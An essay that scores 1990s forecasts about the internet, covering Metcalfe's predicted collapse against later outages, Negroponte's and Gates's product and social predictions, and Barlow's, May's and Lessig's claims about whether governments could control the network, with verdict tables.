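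On 4 October 2021 Facebook and its other services, including WhatsApp and Instagram, went offline for nearly six hours, according to Reuters' *Facebook says root cause of outage was faulty configuration change* (2021). Facebook counted 2.81 billion people using at least one of these services on an average day that September, and 3.58 billion over the month. The table applies Metcalfe's method to this outage and to two figures from Millward's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026). The Iranian estimate assumes 70 million users and 18 full days offline, ignoring brief restorations.

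| Event | People × hours | User-hours lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netcom, June 1996 | 400,000 × 13 | 5.2 million |
| AOL, August 1996 | 6.3 million × 18.75 | 118 million |
| All UK broadband outages in a year, to March 2026 | 22.4 million people, about 10.7 hours each | 239 million |
| Facebook, October 2021 | 2.81 to 3.58 billion × 6 | 17 to 21 billion |
| Iran's state shutdown, January 2026 | 70 million × 432 | 30 billion |

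By Metcalfe's arithmetic, Facebook's failure was about 17 to 21 gigalapses, but that figure depends heavily on counting people who were not trying to use the service. If each daily user would have spent one hour a day on these apps, spread evenly around the clock, the loss falls to about 0.7 billion user-hours, less than one gigalapse. At an hour and a half a day, it passes one billion.

England was mostly right about growth. Between 1996 and 2021 the number of internet users rose from about 60 million to about 5 billion. Scaling up the AOL outage by the same factor gives nearly 10 billion user-hours, so growth alone would have made it several times larger than a gigalapse. But he left out the concentration of users on a single company's services. AOL served about a tenth of the world's users in 1996, while more than half used a Facebook service on a typical day in 2021. This is why the Facebook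 outage did more damage than AOL's, even relative to the size of the internet, although it was only a third as long.

The causes don't support Metcalfe's mechanism either. Netcom's trouble began when an engineer mistakenly typed an ampersand, and AOL's began with scheduled maintenance. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) reports that Facebook's engineers disrupted the links between the company's data centres with commands they issued during routine maintenance. None of these outages happened because demand outran flat-rate revenue. Iran's government turned the network off on purpose, so that case offers little evidence about engineering. The rest of the internet remained available during Facebook's 2021 outage, which doesn't fit well with the collapse Metcalfe described to Garfinkel, when he said he had been thinking of the great power blackout of 1965.

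Scott Bradner, a network engineer at Harvard, had the better forecast at the time. Bradner (1996) argued in *the Net through doom colored glasses* that the whole system was unlikely to collapse because the internet consisted of hundreds of thousands of separately managed networks. He also expected outages at single companies to grow as those companies gained customers, and both claims have held up.

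### Why expertise did not help

Metcalfe knew a great deal about how networks fail, which may have made him overconfident. His ten routes to disaster were technically plausible, but they weren't independent, because nearly all of them required the people running the network, or selling services on it, to see a problem coming and fail to respond. A list of ten is persuasive because if the routes were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would happen would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

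The engineers on the NANOG list were watching the same congestion as Metcalfe, usually on their own equipment. One of them, Paul Vixie, told him that he did not understand how good they were at managing growth, or "how the feedback loop between capacity and demand works". Full lines are a warning, but they also give operators a reason to buy more. Metcalfe's great success was a product, and Vixie added that running a service is a different skill from designing a product and that few people excel at both.

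Providers were also adjusting their prices. Garfinkel mentioned that the provider BBN had introduced metered high-speed connections in 1995, the year Metcalfe published his forecast, and that a competitor had followed within months. Metcalfe welcomed this as a recent development.

He also underrated the technologies that might add capacity. In *A Pundit Speaks on the Internet* he dismissed wireless because it would always be slow and expensive, satellite because it could carry too little, and ADSL, which sends data quickly over ordinary phone lines, because its designers had intended it for films. Wireless and ADSL later connected enormous numbers of people. Like the problems Stoll met when he searched for the Battle of Trafalgar, these defects were real in the 1990s, but plenty of customers were willing to pay to have them fixed.

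The response might not have come in time. When Metcalfe announced that he had eaten his column, Tim Gibson, who managed a network operations centre, replied that his colleagues could now stop working 20-hour days with "spit and duct tape". In *Was Bob a year too early?*, even Bradner (1997), who still thought it silly to imagine the whole internet collapsing, found it hard to see how providers could keep ahead of demand, given a growing shortage of fibre and uncertain supplies of faster routers. An observer in January 1997 could reasonably have expected several years of bad service, but Metcalfe had far less reason to be sure of a catastrophe within twelve months.

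## Nicholas Negroponte and Bill Gates, 1995: what people would buy, watch and carry

Clifford Stoll mocked Nicholas Negroponte for predicting that people would soon buy books over the internet. Negroponte also disagreed with Robert Metcalfe, telling *Wired* in 1995 that the network was "scaling very well" and that he did not expect it to crash, according to Elon University. He was right on both counts, but his book *Being Digital*, published at the start of that year, made bolder predictions. Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, followed in November with *The Road Ahead*. Both men expected large and mostly good effects, and both made predictions about gadgets and about society, so we can compare how well each man did on the two subjects.

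Negroponte directed the MIT Media Lab, which spent $25 million a year on merging newspapers, television, learning and computers. More than 150 corporations helped fund the lab, and he was also a partner in a venture capital fund, according to his biography at MIT. In *Life Is About More Than 'Being Digital'*, Garfinkel (1995) called *Being Digital* the finest explanation of the digital revolution to date, but thought Negroponte should have told readers about the corporate money. Gates's commercial interest was more obvious. He wrote his book with Nathan Myhrvold, a Microsoft executive, and the writer Peter Rinearson.

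### Products and habits

Negroponte (1995) opens *El mundo digital*, the Spanish edition of *Being Digital*, with the example of Evian water. Getting a bottle from France to a meeting in California means moving heavy atoms slowly over thousands of kilometres, whereas a song or a news story can travel as bits, almost instantly and for almost nothing. He therefore expected recorded music, films, books and newspapers to stop being shipped as physical objects, and called the change irrevocable and unstoppable.

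The table gives scores for the main claims about products and their use. Undated claims again have about thirty years to come true. The dates in the fourth column are rough and are for the United States, except those for phones.

| Book | Claim | Deadline | Became common | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Being Digital* | Phone calls move from wires to the air | Unclear | 2002 | Right |
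| *Being Digital* | People buy books over the internet | Soon | About 2000 | Right |
| *Being Digital* | People buy newspapers over the internet | Soon | 2010s | Right but late |
| *Being Digital* | Video rental stores go out of business | 2005 | About 2010 | Right but late |
| *Being Digital* | More people find entertainment online than on the television networks | 2000 | 2020s | Right but late |
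| *Being Digital* | Software assembles a newspaper for each reader | Unclear | About 2010 | Partly right |
| *Being Digital* | "Digital butlers" know a subject and their owner | Unclear | Mid-2020s, in part | Partly right |
| *Being Digital* | Cuff links and earrings hold computers that talk by satellite | Early 2000s | Smartwatches, after 2015 | Partly right |
| *Being Digital* | People operate their devices by voice | Unclear | Has not happened | Wrong |
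| *The Road Ahead* | A pocket computer handles messages, schedules, photographs and games | Unclear | Early 2010s | Right |
| *The Road Ahead* | It finds its position by satellite and gives directions | Unclear | Early 2010s | Right |
| *The Road Ahead* | It replaces nearly everything people carry | Unclear | Still incomplete | Partly right |
| *The Road Ahead* | Viewers choose any programme at any time | Unclear | 2010s | Right |
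| *The Road Ahead* | Cable and phone companies lead that change | Unclear | Netflix led it | Partly right |
| *The Road Ahead* | Video on mobile devices stays expensive and unusual | "Some time" | Stayed so until about 2010 | Right |
| *The Road Ahead* | Phones keep roughly their 1995 appearance | Unclear | Touch screens took over after 2007 | Wrong |
| *The Road Ahead* | Buyers compare sellers and prices online | Unclear | Early 2000s | Right |

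Negroponte's most careful argument was about video. In the chapter *Prime Time Is My Time*, he predicted that video rental stores would last less than ten years. Blockbuster had just opened 600 new stores, and its founding chairman argued that films on demand would fail because pay-per-view television had. Negroponte replied that renting a tape was already pay-per-view, since customers paid for one film at a time, and they also had the nuisance of returning it. Shops were still easier to browse than on-screen menus, but he expected better software to change that.

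Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy in 2010, according to Quartz's retrospective on 1990s forecasts, so Negroponte's prediction was about five years too early. Gates drew the same conclusion from video recorders, because people who bothered to record programmes evidently wanted to choose when to watch them.

Negroponte's timing was much worse for entertainment in general. In a passage of *Being Digital* quoted by Elon University, he predicted that the internet would overtake the television networks in 2000. Elon University also records that a research paper by Ellen Hume attributes a softer prediction to him, that Americans would spend more time on the internet than watching network television by 2005. Both dates were too early.

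His forecast about phones is half of the "Negroponte switch", in which phone calls would move from wires to the air and television from the air to wires. Mobile subscriptions have outnumbered fixed lines worldwide since 2002, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The table omits the television half because most American homes already had cable in 1995, so a forecast of no change would have been just as accurate.

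The personalised newspaper is harder to grade. Negroponte called it *The Daily Me*, and imagined a display with a knob, like a volume control, for turning the personalisation up or down. On a Sunday afternoon the reader might turn it down and get *The Daily Us*, with a crossword, some bargains and stories they would never have looked for, in the passage quoted by Elon University. Billions of people now read a personalised feed, but the company that runs it usually controls the knob. (Whether such feeds divide people is a question for a later section.)

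He also underestimated how much readers would dislike paying by the story. According to Elon University, he wrote that he would probably give the reporter John Markoff "two cents" for each story. Readers eventually paid for online news, but mostly by subscribing to whole publications.

Negroponte, as quoted by Elon University, said digital butlers would need information about a subject and about their owner's tastes and acquaintances. By the mid-2020s, chatbots could answer questions on most subjects but usually had much less information about the person asking.

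Gates did better on what people would carry. He described a "wallet PC", a wallet-sized computer connected wirelessly to the global network that would hold hundreds of photographs and show the weather, stock prices and its owner's location. This was a good description of a smartphone, twelve years before the iPhone. Negroponte expected the computer to move into jewellery and communicate through low-orbit satellites. Watches and earphones now have more computing power than a 1995 PC, but most of them connect to their owner's phone.

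Quartz faults Gates for predicting that video on mobile devices would stay expensive and unusual for some time. That seems harsh, because the prediction held for more than a decade. *The Road Ahead* probably looks better here than it should, though, because people mostly quote the passages that came true.

PopMatters calls *Being Digital* prescient about automated recommendations and watching programmes on demand, but says its predictions of devices run entirely by voice and of video calls with miniature holograms now seem foolish. Most people still type and tap, although voice commands exist.

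### One billion users or 300 million?

*Being Digital* contains one forecast with both a number and a date: "My guess is that 1 billion people will be connected by the year 2000." A few weeks before the book appeared, Vinton Cerf forecast 300 million by the end of the decade. In a 1995 survey of internet pioneers, he said "at least 300 million", according to Elon University.

ITU has published different totals for internet users in 2000. ITU (2001) estimated 315 million at the end of 2000. Five years later, ITU put the figure at just under 400 million, which fits the 6.5% of the world's population that it has given since. The table below includes a "no change" forecast of 30 million, the number of users given in *Being Digital*.

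| Forecast for 2000 | Error against 315 million | Error against 400 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cerf, 300 million | −15 million (−5%) | −100 million (−25%) |
| Negroponte, 1 billion | +685 million (+217%) | +600 million (+150%) |
| No change, 30 million | −285 million (−90%) | −370 million (−93%) |

Cerf's forecast was the closest on either figure, though by very different margins. Negroponte's was even worse than "no change" if we measure the error in millions of people. But ratios are a fairer measure for something that grows by multiples. Against the later total, Negroponte's forecast was 2.5 times too high, Cerf's was 1.3 times too low, and "no change" was 13 times too low. Negroponte was right to expect very large growth, but he expected it too soon.

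The number of internet users reached one billion about five years later than predicted. The Japanese ministry, using ITU data, gives 965 million users for 2005, up 11.8% on the year before. If that is a year-end figure and growth continued at the same pace, the total passed one billion in the first half of 2006.

The book gives a growth rate of 10% a month and adds that at this rate, "which is impossible", users would outnumber human beings by about 2003. That date doesn't match the rate. Growth of 10% a month more than triples the total every year, so 30 million users would have overtaken the world's population before the end of 1999. The date of 2003 fits a total that doubles each year. Doubling also turns 30 million into 960 million after five years, so Negroponte's guess of one billion users in 2000 seems to assume the same annual doubling.

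If so, Negroponte knew that growth had to slow but assumed that it would do so after his deadline. In the March 1995 interview *Nicholas Negroponte*, Lasica (1995) asked him why, apart from exponential growth, a fifth of humanity would be online within five years when so many people could not afford basic necessities. The transcript records no response. Negroponte was still citing the forecast in March 1999, and complained that market researchers underestimated the internet's growth, according to Internet News' *Developing Countries To Spur Innovation In E-Commerce, Says Negroponte* (1999). For it to come true, the number of users then had to grow roughly fivefold in 21 months. Instead, growth in 2000 fell to 35%, the lowest rate ITU had recorded.

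The futurist John Naisbitt also said in 1995 that there "could be" a billion users by 2000, according to Elon University.

Cerf's forecast required growth of about 50% a year from Negroponte's starting point, well below the recent trend. He also had no reliable count of users to work from. According to Elon University, calculations based on the analyst John Quarterman's work gave about 3 million active users in August 1994, while Quarterman's own estimate two months later was 13.5 million. The later figure was presumably based on a broader definition.

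Cerf's later forecast was also close, which makes it less likely that the first was luck. He predicted 2.2 billion users by the end of the 2000s, according to IT World Canada's *Father of Internet offers forecast*. ITU expected the total to reach 2 billion by the end of 2010, as reported in TV Technology's *ITU*, so by that estimate he was about 10% too high. His earliest forecast, in 1992, was less accurate. Book and Frontani record that he predicted 100 million American users by the end of the decade and "tens of millions more" abroad. The American figure was about right, but there were well over 200 million users elsewhere.

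He was less accurate about IPv6, a new system of internet addresses. When he gave the figure of "at least 300 million", he added that half the internet might have adopted IPv6 by 1999, if it got going at all. Reaching that level took roughly another 25 years.

### Harmony, nation states and fair markets

*Being Digital* is far less reliable on the social effects of digital technology. Negroponte thought it could draw people into greater world harmony, partly because children who made friends online would be free of old prejudices. In Elon University's *More from Nicholas Negroponte*, he likewise says being digital can "help harmonize people". This claim is too vague to score because "can" allows any outcome. As a forecast of a more peaceful world by the 2020s, it would have been badly wrong.

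Negroponte was more definite about the nation state, predicting that many of its values would give way to those of electronic communities. This was wrong on any natural reading. People joined online communities in enormous numbers, but they still pay taxes to states, fight for them and need their passports. When the pandemic began in 2020, governments closed their borders within weeks. Elsewhere he hedged, writing that "the nation-state may go away" and that governments in fifty years would be both larger and smaller, a forecast that almost any outcome would fit.

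Negroponte also dismissed worries about a gap between rich and poor, saying the real cultural divide would be between generations. Older people in rich countries did lag behind, but he was wrong about which gap would matter more worldwide. Nearly everyone in high-income countries is now online, while most people in low-income countries are not.

His warnings were more accurate. In the book, he predicted that the next decade would bring software piracy, data theft and invasions of privacy, and it did. He also predicted that office workers in America would compete with people doing the same jobs in Asia, and many soon did. Both trends had already begun in 1995, so these forecasts needed less foresight than his predictions of one billion users and the end of the video shop. He overstated another warning, that automation would soon change offices as much as it had changed factories.

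Gates made his main social claim in a chapter called "Friction-Free Capitalism". He expected buyers and sellers to find each other easily, with plenty of information and very low transaction costs, bringing markets closer to the economics textbook ideal. Buyers can now compare prices in seconds (see the table of products). His claim about fairer markets is only partly right, because he expected the old middlemen to be replaced but did not allow for new ones. Many sellers now reach their customers through Amazon, which charges them fees and decides whose products appear first.

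In *Being Digital*, five of the nine claims about products and their use came true in full, but only two of those did so on time. Of the three hopeful claims about society, two were wrong and one was too vague to score. The samples are tiny and someone else might pick different passages, but only a very generous selection would make the claims about society look more accurate than those about products and their use.

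### Why the products were easier

Falling costs explain much of the success of these predictions. *Being Nicholas*, a 1995 profile in *Wired*, describes a five-year-old, $2 million parallel computer at the Media Lab that desktop machines had already overtaken. Anyone who expected this trend to continue could work out that a pocket computer would become affordable, even without knowing who would make it. Quartz credits Gates with this kind of reasoning.

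Negroponte explained the same idea with a worker who earns one cent on the first day of the month and twice as much on each day after that. The daily wage is about $1.3 million on the 28th day and over $10 million on the 31st. He thought computing was entering those last three days. The story is a good guide to the price of computing power, which kept falling, but a poor guide to the number of users, because the population is finite and later users are poorer and harder to connect.

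Negroponte could also see working prototypes. In SBS's *Visionary's dream of true world wide web*, he explains that the Media Lab has 700 people who work on things for so long that "you can extrapolate them". This gave him a large advantage over an outsider, but it also explains some of his misses. The lab also worked on speech and holograms, and a prototype can show that engineers can build something without showing that people will prefer it to a keyboard. For video he had evidence of both feasibility and demand, since the technology was coming and customers were already paying for an inconvenient version of the service.

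Both men learned early what companies planned to build, Negroponte from the lab's sponsors and Gates from Microsoft's partners. Garfinkel's complaint about disclosure is fair, but the sponsors' money doesn't seem to have ruined the product forecasts. If anything, the sponsors' information helped. But the sponsors could tell Negroponte little about whether nations would get along, and he had no prototype or price curve for that either.

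### Gates's late turn, and Luu's verdict

Gates had less foresight about the internet itself. On 26 May 1995 he sent Microsoft's senior staff a memo titled "The Internet Tidal Wave", in which he gave the internet "the highest level of importance". By then Netscape was already selling its browser. Six months later *The Road Ahead* still centred on a future "information highway", a fast interactive network with the internet as its forerunner. He revised the book heavily for a 1996 edition, giving the internet a much larger place.

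What Gates added in 1996 should not count as a 1995 forecast. But his mistake about the network had surprisingly little effect on his other forecasts. A pocket computer needs a wireless connection, and it works the same for its owner whether cable companies or internet providers planned the network. The error mattered most in his predictions about which companies would lead. Although Gates foresaw the pocket computer and Microsoft spent years selling software for such devices, Apple and Google took over the market.

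Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded many old technology forecasts, is more impressed by Gates, Myhrvold and the rest of Microsoft's early leadership. Luu finds "uncanny accuracy" in their vision of the future and in their sense of which technologies would matter most, a judgment that fits the record of the wallet PC. Luu attributes this accuracy to their deep knowledge of the field, constant discussion with others who shared it, and the amount of information flowing into Microsoft.

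Every forecaster on an independently chosen list of futurists had done poorly, so Luu added some people remembered as having a decent record, including Gates. Luu acknowledges that this could introduce bias. We therefore can't infer from the Microsoft group's success how often well-informed insiders get things right.

Luu also considers their timing too vague to score, which affects the comparison with Negroponte. Gates has no claims marked "right but late" in the table because he set no clear deadlines. If he had promised everything by 2005, the pocket computer, the satellite directions and video on demand would all have been late, and he would have two claims right and three right but late, the same as Negroponte.

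## John Perry Barlow, 1996, and Lawrence Lessig, 1999: could governments control the network?

Negroponte expected the nation state to lose ground to electronic communities. John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), told governments they could not rule the internet at all. Three years later the law professor Lawrence Lessig replied that they could, and that online businesses would make it easy for them.

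### The Declaration

On 8 February 1996 President Bill Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act, part of a larger telecommunications law. The Act made it a crime to put "indecent" material online where children could see it. Barlow was at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and he left the closing party to write *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). In his cover e-mail he complained that the Act set a $250,000 fine for words he had heard senators use in their own cafeteria. In the declaration he told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather."

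In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the Act's ban on indecency in *Reno v. ACLU*, so judges, rather than the network itself, defeated the law that had provoked Barlow. As Techdirt's *Also Turning 20 Years Old Today* points out, Section 230 of the Act survived. It protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

Some of Barlow's defenders object to scoring the Declaration as a forecast. Cindy Cohn, who then led the EFF, argues in *Inventing the Future* (Cohn, 2019) that he was trying to invent the future, not predict it. Her best evidence is a 2015 letter to the *Washington Post* in which he said he had known the network could become a total surveillance system, and added, "So I predicted Utopia, hoping to give Liberty a running start."

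That letter came 19 years after the Declaration, when mass surveillance was widely known, so it is weak evidence of what Barlow believed in 1996. He also kept defending the text as true. In *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (Greenberg, 2016), he says he was declaring that cyberspace was "naturally immune to sovereignty and always would be". That claim can be wrong whatever his motive for making it. It is probably fairest to set aside his moral claims and hopes, and score only his claims about what governments and users would be able to do.

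### Why governments were supposed to be powerless

Barlow wrote in slogans, but there is an argument underneath:

1. The network has no borders, so it lies outside every government's territory.
2. Online identities have no bodies, so governments cannot use physical force on them.
3. Filters at national frontiers will soon fail, because information will find another way in.
4. Copying costs nothing, so nobody can keep a work locked up.
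5. Governments therefore cannot enforce their laws online, and users will make their own rules.

Most of this was commonly believed. In *Foucault in Cyberspace* (Boyle, 1997), James Boyle, another law professor, used the name "Internet Holy Trinity" for the technology, geography and content that supposedly protected the network from government control. The argument from technology was the strongest. John Gilmore, another EFF founder, said, "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." The internet cuts messages into packets that can travel by any open path, so a censor has no central exchange to seize.

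Step 2 is the weakest. Barlow wrote near the end of the Declaration that "we continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". Everyone online lives somewhere, and a government that can find a user can send the police. The argument therefore also needs the premise that governments can't find out who is typing.

Eight years before Barlow's 1996 declaration, Tim May, a former Intel physicist, wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1988), which described a world where two people could do business without learning each other's legal names. Encryption would hide what they wrote, and relaying their messages through many computers would hide where they were. A government that cannot see who is paying whom has trouble taxing either of them. May expected this to "alter completely the nature of government regulation", and thought the next ten years would make these methods affordable and "essentially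 unstoppable". He later read the manifesto aloud at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, a group that wanted to protect privacy with encryption.

May acknowledged that some of the results would be bad. He expected criminals to trade stolen material and national secrets, and thought anonymous markets for extortion and even assassination would become possible. Similar forecasts were common by the mid-1990s. In *Imagining the Internet*, Anderson (2005) found people predicting the end of taxes, copyright law and big corporations.

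### Lessig's four regulators

Lessig thought the utopians had described the internet of 1995 fairly well but were wrong to assume that it would stay that way.

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical or technical design of a place or product. He used smoking as an example. A law can ban it, other people can disapprove of it, and a higher price can discourage it. The cigarette's design matters too, because a smelly one is hard to smoke in company and a nicotine-treated one is harder to give up.

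Online, the design consists of software and hardware, which Lessig called code. He illustrated this with America Online, in a passage that *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000) quotes at length. Members could use up to five names, which made it easy to hide their identities from each other. No member could address more than 23 people at once, but the owners could write to everybody. The company could also trace what members did. Members could not break these rules, even though no legislature had passed them.

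Lessig's forecast follows from this:

1. The internet's basic protocols move data without identifying the sender or the content. This is why governments find it hard to regulate.
2. Programmers can add other systems on top that do identify people.
3. Businesses want such systems, because they need secure payments and protection against fraud and copying.
4. Once the systems exist, governments can require people to use them, and enforcing the law becomes cheap.

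In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (Lessig, 2000), he described certificates showing that a user was over 18, or an American, or a lawyer. A careful design would reveal only the fact that the website needed, rather than everything on the certificate, but he saw no reason to expect such a design unless customers or the law demanded it.

Others had reached similar conclusions earlier. Boyle argued in 1997 that internet libertarians were overlooking the state's ability to enforce its rules through private companies and built-in technology. Lessig gave much of the credit to two science-fiction writers, Vernor Vinge and Tom Maddox, who spoke at a conference in the spring of 1996, within months of Barlow's Declaration. Vinge described chips that would report to the government, and Maddox described an alliance between government and commerce.

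David Post, a law professor with libertarian sympathies, accepted most of Lessig's description but disagreed mainly about the remedy. He thought people would protect their freedom best by choosing among many competing designs, while Lessig wanted collective decisions about which values to build in. Post's approach works only if people can get the design they want, which depends partly on whether their government allows it.

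### Borders and bodies

The first serious test of whether governments could control the network came in 2000, when a Paris court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Yahoo replied that it couldn't tell which visitors were French. The court consulted three experts, including Vinton Cerf. They estimated that Yahoo could locate about 70% of French users from their network addresses, and could raise the figure to nearly 90% by asking the others their nationality.

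Yahoo was already showing advertisements in French to visitors from France, so businesses had developed a way to identify where users were before the court asked for one, much as Lessig expected. In January 2001 Yahoo banned the items from its auctions worldwide but denied that the ruling was the reason.

The European Union also regulates foreign companies through its General Data Protection Regulation, which since 2018 has applied to companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, which owns Facebook, €1.2 billion for sending European users' data to the United States. Europe can enforce the law against Meta because the company has offices, staff and advertisers there. A foreign blogger with none of these is much safer from enforcement, so Barlow's first premise still holds for some people.

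The second premise did worse. In 2016 Barlow conceded to Greenberg that governments could imprison or torture opponents they tracked down. Yet in *Does Cyberspace Exist* (2016), an essay for the Freedom of the Press Foundation the same month, he still maintained that anyone "reasonably savvy technically" could say whatever they liked "without fear of reprisal". That may be true of experts who never make a mistake, but it is not true of most people. According to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest edition of Freedom House's yearly survey, Iran imprisoned around 50,000 people during the protests of January 2026, some of them only for what they had posted. Police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days over a joke on Facebook.

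### Filters and shutdowns

Barlow said China, Germany, France, Russia, Singapore, Italy and the United States were putting up "guard posts" at the frontiers of cyberspace. He thought these might work "for a small time". In 1997, Boyle described the usual reasoning that internet access was like a tap with only two settings, "off" and "full", and no government that wanted a modern economy could leave it off.

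China has taken a middle course for more than two decades, blocking chosen foreign sites while letting most business traffic through. Vesteinsson reports that it has also required people to register for internet services under their real names since at least 2012. Barlow replied in 2016 that the Chinese government wanted its smartest people to be able to reach the smartest people elsewhere. That is a fair explanation of why the filters leak, but such leaks are not the failure he had forecast.

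Other governments do shut off internet access. Access Now's *Rising and resisting in the darkness* (2026) counted at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* put the 2023 figure at 289. Some of the rise may come from better monitoring, and the count gives a shutdown in one district the same weight as a nationwide one.

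Shutdowns are also slightly awkward evidence for Lessig, because they stop shops and banks as well as protesters, so a government that resorts to one has presumably found its filters inadequate. Iran and Russia have been working to reduce that disruption. After the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026, Iran cut off most of its population for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown Freedom House has recorded. By May, phone companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages that reached the outside world, at five times the usual price, to customers who accepted surveillance. Russia keeps a list of approved services that providers should leave running during shutdowns, though people found some of them unavailable during those of May 2026.

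Satellite internet fits Barlow's expectation of a world "blanketed in bit-bearing media", but it does little to save his third premise, because governments can disrupt it too. Access Now recorded 14 cuts to satellite internet in 2025, up from four the year before, and Iran jammed signals from Starlink, the largest satellite provider. Governments can also seize dishes and arrest their owners.

Freedom House has reported 16 consecutive years of decline in internet freedom. In the 2026 edition of its report, conditions worsened in 16 of 38 countries and improved in 8. The previous edition, *Freedom on the Net 2025*, covered 72 countries, of which 27 got worse and 17 got better. The two sets of counts aren't directly comparable because Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries in between. The scores reflect laws and arrests as well as technology, and a long decline doesn't mean that people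 can say less than they could in 1996, when hardly anyone was online.

Bangladesh and The Gambia were exceptions. Bangladesh improved the most for two years running, after an uprising removed its prime minister in August 2024, and it had its first year without a shutdown since 2016. The Gambia's steady gains also followed the removal of a repressive leader. In both countries people became freer online because they changed their government. Barlow thought online freedom did not depend on governments, so his theory gives no reason to expect this. Lessig's theory does, because he wrote in *Code version 2.0* (Lessig, 2006) that liberty online would come "from a state of a certain kind".

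### Proof of age

The closest match to Lessig's forecast came more than 25 years later. Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect in December 2025, and companies had removed around 5 million accounts by March 2026. Indonesia followed that month. By June 2026, 10 of the 38 countries in Freedom House's survey had proposed, passed or put into effect age checks for social media or other non-pornographic material. Nineteen American states had also passed such laws for social media, although lawsuits had paused most of them.

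In *Reno*, the Supreme Court relied partly on the finding that most websites had no cheap and reliable way to check a visitor's age. In June 2025 the court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on sites with sexual material. The Texas law is narrower than the 1996 Act, and the cases differ in other ways. But better technology had removed one practical objection to such laws. Lessig thought freedoms that depend on technical obstacles would disappear in this way.

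Lessig expected businesses to build identification for their own purposes and governments to use it afterwards. Age checks only partly followed that order. Governments required them, but the largest platforms could comply quickly because they had already collected enough data about their users to guess many people's ages from their behaviour.

Lessig's worry about careless design also looks justified. Discord, a chat service, let users appeal its guesses about their age by sending identity documents, and a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed 70,000 photographs of those documents. In April 2026 Turkey's parliament passed a bill that would run age checks through the government's identity system, effectively tying every social media account to a real name.

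Many teenagers got round the Australian ban. In one early survey, 85% of under-16s said they were still using social media. In another study, more than 60% of 14- and 15-year-olds said the same, and 57% of those said they had manipulated the checks.

### What the utopians got right

May's best forecast was about encryption. Billions of people now use messaging apps that encrypt their conversations so that even the company running the app cannot read them. Barlow told Greenberg that he could speak "absolutely freely" with Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who exposed American mass surveillance, even though the National Security Agency (NSA) presumably wanted to listen.

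The utopians' most impressive success owes a good deal to the American state as well as to mathematics. The US government used to restrict the publication of encryption software, and Cohn describes the 1999 case in which an appeals court ruled that such software was protected speech. Greenberg adds that Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and Tor, which hides a user's location, received US government money.

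Cryptocurrency arrived in 2009 and made much of May's market real. Greenberg reports that after the FBI closed Silk Road, an online drug market, its successors were selling close to $100 million of drugs a year. Criminal gangs now commit the extortion May predicted by locking companies' files and demanding payment in cryptocurrency. However, most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every payment, so investigators can often follow the money. Most people also buy cryptocurrency from exchanges that check their identity. Tax revenue in the mostly rich countries of the OECD is about a third of national income, as it was in 2000.

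Tools for getting past filters also still work for people with some skill and patience. Freedom House found that 21 of 72 governments had tried to block such tools, according to TechRadar's *From age verification to weakening encryption*, which suggests that the tools are effective. Barlow could also point to file sharing, which survived the lawsuits that destroyed Napster.

Barlow's forecast that users would write their own social contract was less accurate. Cohn, who admired him, concludes that users haven't done this at scale and now ask large companies to police speech instead. Wikipedia is the obvious exception. Lessig dedicated his second edition to it, calling it "the one surprise that teaches more than everything here".

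### Verdicts

May's ten-year period ended in 1998. Barlow and Lessig mostly gave no dates, so their claims are again judged over about thirty years. Lessig's thirty years end in 2029, so the verdicts on his claims are slightly provisional.

| Forecaster | Claim | Kind | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barlow | Governments cannot enforce their laws online | Effect | Courts, fines and arrests all reach internet users | Wrong |
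| Barlow | Filters at national frontiers soon fail | Technology | China's have lasted more than two decades, with leaks | Wrong |
| Barlow | People copy works freely whatever the law says | Use | Piracy survived, but many people pay for subscriptions | Partly right |
| Barlow | Users govern themselves | Effect | Wikipedia does, but the large platforms do not | Partly right |
| May | People can communicate anonymously | Technology | Anonymous e-mail services existed by the early 1990s | Right |
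| May | Anonymous markets serve criminals | Use | They became common in the 2010s | Right but late |
| May | Governments lose much of their power to tax and regulate | Effect | Tax revenue held up | Wrong |
| Lessig | Businesses build identification into the network | Technology | They track users closely, but general certificates never caught on | Partly right |
| Lessig | Governments use what businesses build to enforce the law | Effect | Location and age checks both depend on it | Right |
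| Lessig | Control becomes perfect | Effect | Encryption and evasion are widespread | Wrong |
| Lessig | Owners are about to get perfect control over copying | Technology | Online music shops had dropped most copy protection by 2009 | Wrong |
| Lessig | Washington will not control a spying, invasive network | Effect | Washington spied on an enormous scale but did not take control | Partly right |

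Barlow and Lessig disagreed about whether governments could regulate the network, and Lessig was right, though his advantage looks small if one merely counts verdicts. A simple forecast that governments would censor the internet much as they had censored newspapers would also have been more accurate than Barlow's. But Lessig's account of commerce and design explains why democracies with strong free-speech traditions would start checking people's ages, which the simple forecast would not have done.

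Lessig was too sure of how far control would go. Programmers can change the network, but they will not necessarily all change it in the same direction. Some companies found that they could sell privacy, and music shops found that customers disliked locked files. Lessig admitted in 2006 that some of his predictions had not come true "yet", and that friends called his forecast about digital identity a "whopper". He said he was more confident of that forecast than before, but wasn't sure what time horizon he had in mind in 1999.

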